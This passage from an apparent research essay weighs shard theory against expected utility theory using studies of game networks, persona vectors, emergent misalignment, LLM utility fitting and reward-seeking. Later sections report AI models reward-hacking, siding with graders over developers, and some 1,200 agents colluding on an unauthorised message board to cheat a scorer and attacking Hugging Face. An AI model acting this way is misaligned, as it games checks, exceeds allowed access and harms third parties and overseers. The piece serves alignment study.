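Taufeeque and colleagues compare these numbers to a learned estimate of future reward, like V in the example of the rude reply. But the comparison is imperfect, because each step in the game reduces the reward by 0.1 and the numbers don't measure a route's length. The network normally takes the shorter route only because that route tends to connect first. To show this, the researchers started the network with two partly built plans, for routes of 13 and 7 squares, each with two squares missing. It chose the longer route, which reduced its reward by at least 0.6. When the longer plan had three squares missing and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. They think the network probably counts the squares in its plan when it predicts its future reward. If so, some part of the network has information about length, but that part doesn't choose the route.

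They argue that their network is a mesa-optimiser, Evan Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 term for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. That seems fair, since the network does search for a way to get boxes onto targets. But it scores individual pushes instead of complete outcomes, and timing affects which route it chooses, so it is not an explicit maximiser in the strict sense. Pope's idea of preferences that act on a plan as it takes shape fits the network more closely.

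The network doesn't look much like a collection of rival desires either. It applies the same weights to every square of the board, and four other networks that the researchers trained separately developed the same basic mechanism. The network therefore scores plans the same way throughout Sokoban. But the game has only one aim, so we can't infer from this how the network would weigh two aims in different contexts.

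These studies also support shard theory's assumption that small learned rules can combine into a planner, for which Pope and Turner had little evidence. In them, reward produced rules as simple as extending a route by one square, and together these rules can search, backtrack and choose. The connections that make competing routes suppress each other appeared within the first 1 per cent of training.

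### Look-ahead and caution in chess

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, combines its network with a search that engineers wrote. Several groups have studied the network on its own, which picks a move after a single pass over the position. Its training provided more help than the Sokoban networks received, because it was rewarded for matching the moves that the full search rated best. But nothing in its design requires it to look ahead.

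*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of a chess network on puzzles that a weaker network failed. In each puzzle, the player has one winning move, the opponent replies, and the player follows up. The researchers replaced the network's internal numbers for one square at a time with numbers from a slightly altered board. Doing this to the square where the follow-up lands had an unusually large effect, lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent on average. A probe could also read the follow-up from the network's internal state with 92 per cent accuracy.

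They did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that it does. In positions with two good continuations, interfering with the squares that mattered for one often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found that one component that carries information from the follow-up to the first move matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and much less in other puzzles. This shows that the network calculates differently in different contexts, but not that its preferences differ between them.

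A later study bears more directly on whether a single score determines the network's move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would play if it stopped after each of its layers. In thousands of difficult puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first partway through but not at the end. These "forgotten" puzzles often required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. It still seemed to look ahead in these positions, because the researchers could read the winning continuation from its state and interfere with it as before. They found that the last layers increasingly favour safe play.

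To test whether this caution was responsible, the researchers altered the network's state so that it put less weight on the opponent's threats. The altered network found the right move in 71.7 per cent of a separate set of forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that the original network had missed but failed 129 that the original had solved, so the caution is often useful.

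The network has a second output, which predicts the result of the game. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. This shouldn't happen so often if one evaluation of outcomes determined everything the network did. However, the network evaluates one position at a time, so it hadn't compared those two ratings when it chose. The full engine does compare such ratings, and with enough search it finds the forgotten moves. In this case, the search that engineers built makes the whole system behave more like a maximiser than the network does alone.

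A shard theorist could describe the caution as an influence that formed in ordinary games and overrides the look-ahead in unusual ones. An expected utility theorist could answer that the network's only goal is winning, and that its caution is a mistaken belief about how to win. Sandmann and colleagues' results somewhat favour the second reading, since even the network's training would have rewarded the sacrifice. But a theorist who defends the second reading this way gives up the claim that the network is an explicit maximiser, and claims only that it would choose differently if it made no mistakes.

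### Traits and characters in language models

Language models have had to handle far more kinds of situations than any game-playing network. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies of language models that found something similar to the forgotten puzzles. Researchers can read the correct answer from the model's state partway through its layers, but later layers replace it, for instance with an answer that agrees with the user.

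Much of the recent work concerns character traits. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, describes a method for finding these traits inside a model. They instructed a model to be flattering, for example, and then to avoid flattery, and subtracted its average internal state in the second case from its average state in the first. The result is a direction, a pattern of numbers that researchers can add to the model's state, much as Turner's group did with the cheese vector. Adding it made the model more flattering. The method also worked for malice and for making up facts, so researchers can to some extent strengthen or weaken these traits separately.

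This looks like what shard theory predicts, but a trait applies more broadly than a shard. The shards in Pope and Turner's examples respond to particular things such as juice, whereas a flattering model may flatter people about their poems, politics and business plans. The direction has been useful to researchers because it is much the same across these subjects.

Experiments with narrow training make the difference clearer. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. When they then asked it a selected set of questions about other things, it gave malicious answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time, whereas the original model almost never did.

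A simple shard account would instead predict little effect on conversations about dinner guests or the future of humanity, because the training strengthened the writing of bad code in response to requests for code. Shard theorists can reply that the effect depends on which contexts the model treats as alike, and that the model may represent all these conversations as requests for help. This reply is reasonable, but it means that nobody can predict how widely a shard will affect behaviour without studying the model's representations.

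Other results in the same study support the reply. When the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a class on computer security, the same code didn't produce the broad change, so what the model learned depended on what the code implied about its writer. The researchers also trained a model to write flawed code only when a certain phrase was present, and it then behaved maliciously only with that phrase, which shows that an entire manner of behaving can depend on context.

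In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause by comparing the model's internal state before and after such training. They found a feature that became more active afterwards and had originally responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model malicious, and weakening it made a malicious one behave better. Training on a few hundred harmless examples also largely reversed the malicious behaviour. The narrow training seems to have brought out a kind of character the model had already learned to imitate from text, which would explain why so few examples changed so much.

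This is closer to a single switch of character than to many small influences, but the same training can produce a narrow change alongside the broad one. Anna Soligo and colleagues trained a smaller model on bad medical advice, confining the changes to nine tiny additions to the network. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they report that six of the additions made the model worse in general, while two mainly affected its medical answers. They also used one direction to remove most of the bad behaviour from models they had trained on different data.

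The switch also has more than two positions. For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues had several models play 275 characters and compared the resulting internal states. The states differed most in how closely they resembled that of the model's usual helpful assistant. Some conversations, such as those with emotionally distressed users or about the model's own nature, tended to move the model away from the assistant without anyone asking it to play a role.

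Shard theory can accommodate this if a character is a group of influences that become active together. But according to the theory, reward builds values, and most of these characters come from learning to predict text. Reward, or further training on examples, then makes some of them more likely to appear. Prediction, which Pope treats mainly as a source of knowledge, also seems to supply ready-made sets of values here.

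Expected utility theory has a different difficulty. If a phrase in the prompt can turn a helpful model into a malicious one, no plausible fixed ranking of outcomes describes both, unless the outcomes include who is speaking. A theorist could instead give each character its own utility function and let the context determine which character appears. The theory would then describe the characters rather than the network, and each character would need reasonably consistent preferences. Finding a direction for malice or flattery doesn't show that a character has them, because a model can be malicious in every conversation without ranking one harm above another.

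## Do language models choose as if they had one utility function?

To test whether language models rank outcomes consistently, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models about many pairs of outcomes and checked whether a single set of numbers could reproduce each model's answers. They concluded that more capable models have more coherent utility functions, and that these models have values in a meaningful sense.

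### Fitting numbers to forced choices

The researchers wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked a model which of two outcomes it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the two options because some models favour one letter. They couldn't ask about all of the nearly 125,000 possible pairs, so a program repeatedly picked pairs whose order was still uncertain.

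A model may answer the same question differently on different tries, so no fixed ranking will fit its answers exactly. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used a random-utility model, in which the utility of each outcome varies around an average. If μ is the average and σ the spread, the chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ, like the logistic function in the example of the baby, turns a difference into a probability. Suppose a horse has an average utility of 1.0, a kayak has 0.5, and both have a spread of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(0.71), so the model should choose the horse 76 per cent of the time. A computer finds the averages and spreads that best match the answers, and the researchers then test them on other pairs.

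The fit improved with capability, as measured by scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven newer models, with outcomes about countries, religions, animals and policies. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing.

Cycles, in which a model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, became rarer as models improved. Choosing at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The largest models produced one less than 1 per cent of the time, so their choices were almost always transitive. The rate is low partly because the outcomes on the list are so varied. Anyone with a rough sense of better and worse will prefer a kayak to an asteroid strike, so most sets of three outcomes are unlikely to produce a cycle.

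The evidence on completeness is weaker. Larger models chose the same outcome more reliably across different versions of a question, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a form of completeness. But completeness allows indifference, so a model that was indifferent between all 500 outcomes would satisfy it even if its choices were unreliable. To find one of Thornley's preferential gaps, a researcher would have to take two options between which the model had no preference, improve one slightly, and see whether the model still had no preference.

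One of their examples comes close to this. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently took the money when the sum rose to $10,000, and the car when the sum fell to $1,000. The researchers infer that it was indifferent at $3,000 and used "A" to express this. But they changed the sum by thousands of dollars, so GPT-4o may have had a gap from $2,500 to $5,000.

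### One lottery by hand

A ranking is enough to explain choices between guaranteed outcomes, but expected utility theory also requires an agent to value a gamble at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. To test whether models do this, Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries to the list of outcomes. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices, as they did for the other outcomes, and compared it with that average.

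Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's fitted utilities are 0 for receiving nothing, 0.6 for a mug and 1.2 for $100. A coin toss for $100 or nothing should then be worth 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.6, and the model should choose it over the mug half the time. If the model instead chooses the toss 66 per cent of the time, and every spread is 0.5, the fitted utility of the toss is about 0.9, so the error for this lottery is 0.3.

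The average error shrank as models became more capable, and this was also true for lotteries whose probabilities the model had to work out for itself. For example, the utility that models assigned to a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities they assigned to victories by the individual candidates.

A model could satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and still produce a large error. A function that assigned 0 to getting nothing, 0.4 to the mug and 1 to $100 would value the toss at 0.5, which puts all four options in the right order. The error arises because the researchers took their numbers from how often the model chose each outcome, whereas the theorem's utilities come from choices between lotteries. A small error is more informative, because numbers that fit choices between outcomes need not predict choices between lotteries.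 But an average could hide a pattern such as Allais's, which appears only with particular gambles.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) offers further support in a narrower domain, choices between investments. It reports that transitivity, continuity and a preference for more over less held perfectly or nearly so. Consistency is harder to achieve across different kinds of question. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) describes a test in which a model reads what someone wants from a flight, a flat or a hotel room, then answers several types of question about that person's choices. If one utility function in dollars can't reproduce all the answers, some of them must be wrong about the person. The paper reports that the answers were inconsistent, though they concerned someone else's preferences and not the model's own.

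Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other sums after delays of up to five years. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, which divides a payment by 1 plus a constant times the delay, and the curve fitted better as models became more capable. If the constant is 0.1 per month, an agent would take $1,000 today over $1,050 in a month, which is worth about $955 now. But it would choose $1,050 in 25 months, worth $300 now, over $1,000 in 24 months, worth $294. Pope and Turner cite this pattern as evidence for shards in people, but language models may simply have learned it from text that people wrote.

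### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the wording. They translated the questions into seven languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long stretches of code. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version barely changed.

Changing the model's role had a much larger effect. The researchers told a model that it was a particular American politician and measured its utilities. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, but those as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. Playing Trump does not mean that the model has adopted his values. If one sentence can replace the whole utility function, the function belongs to a character the model is playing, and the usual assistant may be another such character.

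In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models of the time 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

They also asked the models to judge cover letters, in versions that sounded, for instance, more individualist or more collectivist. The models' leanings depended on whether they compared two letters or rated each one separately, and on whether they had to give reasons. Casting the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach made a clear difference on only three of the six cultural dimensions.

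According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In their other experiment, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o about lives in the same 11 countries, using a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and it chose "No preference" every time. When they removed that option, it favoured some countries over others.

Both findings may be correct. A doctor who believes that all patients matter equally might say so when asked outright, but still show a slight bias if someone forced her to choose between them hundreds of times. Shard theorists can say that the neutral option activates a learned commitment to equality. An expected utility theorist has to decide which set of answers reflects the utility function, because one function can't value the lives both equally and unequally.

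The choices behind the ten-to-one rate may also be less extreme than it suggests. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve in which the utility of saving N lives is a × ln N + b. If a is only 0.1, saving ten times as many people adds 0.23 to utility, so a difference of 0.23 between two countries implies an exchange rate of ten to one. But if every spread is 0.5 and the numbers of lives are equal, the model will choose the favoured country only 63 per cent of the time. A model could therefore reach such a rate mostly because its choices depend little on the number of people saved.

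Khan and colleagues mainly varied how they asked, while Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the model's task. Five models chose between 50 outcomes, either as part of writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script, or without any such task. The researchers fitted separate utilities for each setting.

The broad order of the outcomes was almost the same in every setting, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other settings.

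Exchange rates also varied across the five settings, and for the median pair of outcomes the highest rate was about 2.5 times the lowest. Noise would produce some of this gap, because the highest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the lowest, and a ratio becomes unstable when one outcome is worth almost nothing. But noise is unlikely to explain all of it. In a related experiment on opinions about countries, Llama 70B's choices differed significantly in 37 per cent of comparisons between settings, compared with 10 per cent of tests that reworded the question and 5 per cent of tests that changed the randomness of the model's output.

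Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting, and Llama 8B, the smallest model, was the least. This is compatible with the finding that larger models are more coherent, since a more capable model may be both more consistent within each setting and better at identifying the setting.

An expected utility theorist can reply that the model has one stable aim, such as giving users what they want, and believes that people want different things from a school essay and a Reddit post. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the preferences change or only the model's idea of what the user expects. But the theorist's explanation would also apply to a bare question, where someone asks the model to choose between A and B without giving it a writing task. The researchers regard the absence of a task as another context, and they found that models reason about bare questions in a formal, hedged style,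 much as they do in an essay. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues measured might then describe what a model thinks it ought to say when asked such a question.

### How averaging can hide context

A random-utility model can fit a set of choices very well even if the choices come from two different sets of preferences. In this invented example, a language model chooses which project a town should fund, answering half of the questions while writing a school essay and half while writing a forum post.

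| Choice | School essay | Forum post | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library over dog shelter | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Dog shelter over park bench | 80% | 96% | 88% |
| Library over park bench | 98% | 82% | 90% |

If the spreads make the denominator of the formula equal 1, utilities of 0 for the bench, 1.18 for the shelter and 1.30 for the library reproduce the last column almost exactly. That column has no cycles, and the model appears nearly indifferent between the library and the shelter. But in each setting the model strongly prefers one of the two, and its preference reverses between settings. The fitted function would therefore predict the model's next choice poorly, unless someone picked the setting by tossing a coin.

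If a choice of the library over the shelter counts as 1 and the reverse as 0, the variance of all the choices together is 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.25. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 within the essay and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 within the forum post, an average of about 0.125. So about half of what looks like noise in the pooled data is a difference between settings.

Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the order of the options, though they did not pool different writing tasks. With this averaging, a model that always answers "A" is recorded as choosing each outcome half the time. Averaging made the answers fit a utility function much better, which the researchers take as strong evidence that models express indifference by always answering "A". However, averaging would also improve the fit if some models had a habit of answering "A" that overrode weak preferences. That habit would be a contextual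 influence in shard theory's sense, and averaging would remove it from the data.

### From choices to conduct

If a utility function guides a model's behaviour, it should affect more than the model's answers to questions about preferences. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 per cent of the time. That is well above chance for a long list, but in almost 40 per cent of cases the models didn't name that option.

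In a harder test, Zhou and Ackerman asked each of their seven models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked that outcome either highly or near the bottom. Three other language models, which were not told what the sponsor had promised, then compared an entry written for a high-ranked outcome with one written for a low-ranked outcome.

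Excluding ties, the entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the 8,400 comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Larger differences in utility did not change the result. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not produce better work than a prompt with no promised outcome.

The models could have written better entries. When the prompt urged them to make an effort, their entries won 77 per cent of the time. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, quality fell, and the entries won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with those written when the sponsor promised nothing.

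An expected utility theorist could say that the models didn't believe the sponsor was real. This is plausible, but the models evidently took some notice of the promise when the cause was harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so a learned aversion may have been active during the writing task while the preferences from the questionnaire were not. Shard theory allows for this, but it didn't predict which preferences would carry over to the writing task, and the experiment didn't examine any shards.

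Preferences do seem to matter when the model is choosing what to work on. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty models from ten companies chose between tasks and then had to carry out the ones they chose. Some tasks were agentic, meaning the model acts over several steps instead of just giving an answer. The models chose the short version of a task more often when it was tedious than when it was creative, and all twenty had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted which charities they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

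Mazeika and colleagues also found that capable models have similar utilities, and they suspect this is because the models learned from similar text. If so, the models acquired much of their preference ranking by learning to predict text, before any training with rewards. The characters that researchers find inside these models seem to have come from learning to predict text too.

### When errors are inconsistent

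An agent can also fail to act like a maximiser because its behaviour is erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing a different wrong thing each time. They divided a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a bias of 4 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 16. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 half the time averages 10, so it has no bias, but its variance is 16. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second, although their mean squared errors are equal.

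The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released by mid-2025, on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This doesn't seem to be only because longer tasks tend to be harder, since the pattern also appeared between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though the longer attempts were about as accurate.

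Increasing model size didn't reliably reduce error-incoherence. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. A larger reasoning budget reduced error-incoherence slightly in most models. Averaging several answers reduced it much more, but an agent usually can't repeat an action many times and average the results.

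Inconsistent errors are different from contextual values. A model that always chose the library in essays and the shelter in forum posts would have contextual preferences, and we could predict its choices perfectly once we knew the setting. If it instead chose at random in both settings, its choices would vary a great deal, but not because of context. Hägele and colleagues mostly measured variation between attempts at the same task. For the exam questions they also changed the sample questions in the prompt, so context may have contributed a little to the variation.

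Inconsistent errors are also compatible with a single goal. In one experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. That was the only goal in the training data, yet error-incoherence rose with every step the networks took. Larger networks made smaller errors overall, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers suggest that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. An expected utility theorist can describe the networks as maximising one utility function imperfectly.

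Hägele and colleagues also argue that almost none of the ways a complex system could behave amount to optimising a fixed quantity. This is true, but training doesn't pick systems at random. Almost none of those ways amount to playing good chess either, yet training produces strong chess players. They give a better reason for caution themselves, which is that they chose tasks for which the training objective was close to what people wanted. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors will come to dominate as models improve.

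### Do current models pursue reward?

Turner argued in 2022 that reward shapes an agent's values without necessarily becoming the agent's goal. This was hard to test in language models, because a model whose goal is to satisfy its grader behaves identically to one whose goal is to do what its developers intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to distinguish them. The researchers train a model further on invented documents that make it believe the grader rewards something that conflicts with what users or developers want. They then measure how often the model follows the grader and how often it follows the users or developers.

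They applied this to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capability, with no safety training. On coding and alignment tasks, these versions often sided with the grader, and tended to do so more as reinforcement learning went on. The researchers also trained gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, to reward-hack, meaning to get reward by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Their measure of how far behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference rose from 33 per cent in the original model to 86 per cent after this training.

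This is good evidence because the test changes what the model believes about the grader and observes how the model then behaves, much as one would test whether a rat wants food by moving the food. The result supports Chan's argument that training on many tasks favours an aim common to all of them. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that trained systems care little about reward, but Turner already thought it fairly likely that they would care about it to some extent. The result does not yet refute his stronger prediction, that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a system that cares mainly about its reward signal, because the o3 versions didn't always side with the grader, and wanting a grader's approval is not quite the same as wanting the reward signal.

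An incident in July 2026 shows how far such behaviour can go outside a controlled test. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, an automatically scored set of computer-security challenges, when the agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

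In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on any of the challenges, then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept it. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes the investigators' view that the attack on Hugging Face "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

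On an expected utility reading, the agents' goal was a passing score, and everything else was a means to it. Learning how a scorer works has no obvious value except as a way to get that score. The agents also pursued this goal for days, whereas the work of Hägele and colleagues suggests that long tasks would end in scattered errors. The researchers' caveat about rewarding the wrong thing may apply here.

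A shard theorist would say that training had strengthened the habit of satisfying whatever program checks the work, and that an automated scorer activated it. The scores came from an evaluation and need not have affected training, which favours this reading over the idea that the agents wanted reward itself. An agent that cared only about its training reward, and knew that the score wouldn't affect it, would have had no reason to pursue a high score. But the agents may not have known whether the scores affected training, and an agent that wanted high scores for their own sake would have behaved in the same way.

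The agents also didn't all act alike. The LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* includes the reasoning of one agent that noticed what another was doing, called it malicious and decided to stay away. If these agents were copies of one model, the thought that the activity was malicious may have activated an influence on this agent's choices that stayed inactive in the others. An expected utility theorist could answer that all the agents cared about avoiding harm to some degree, and that this one better understood what was happening.

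Experimenters could test these readings by giving agents a harmless task with a flawed scorer and convincing some of them that nobody will record the score or use it in training. Agents that want reward should then stop exploiting the flaw, while agents with a habit of satisfying scorers should continue. The experimenters could also hide the scorer and tell the agents that someone will grade their work later. An agent with a fixed desire for high scores should care just as much about this grade, but a shard that responds to visible scorers should have less influence.
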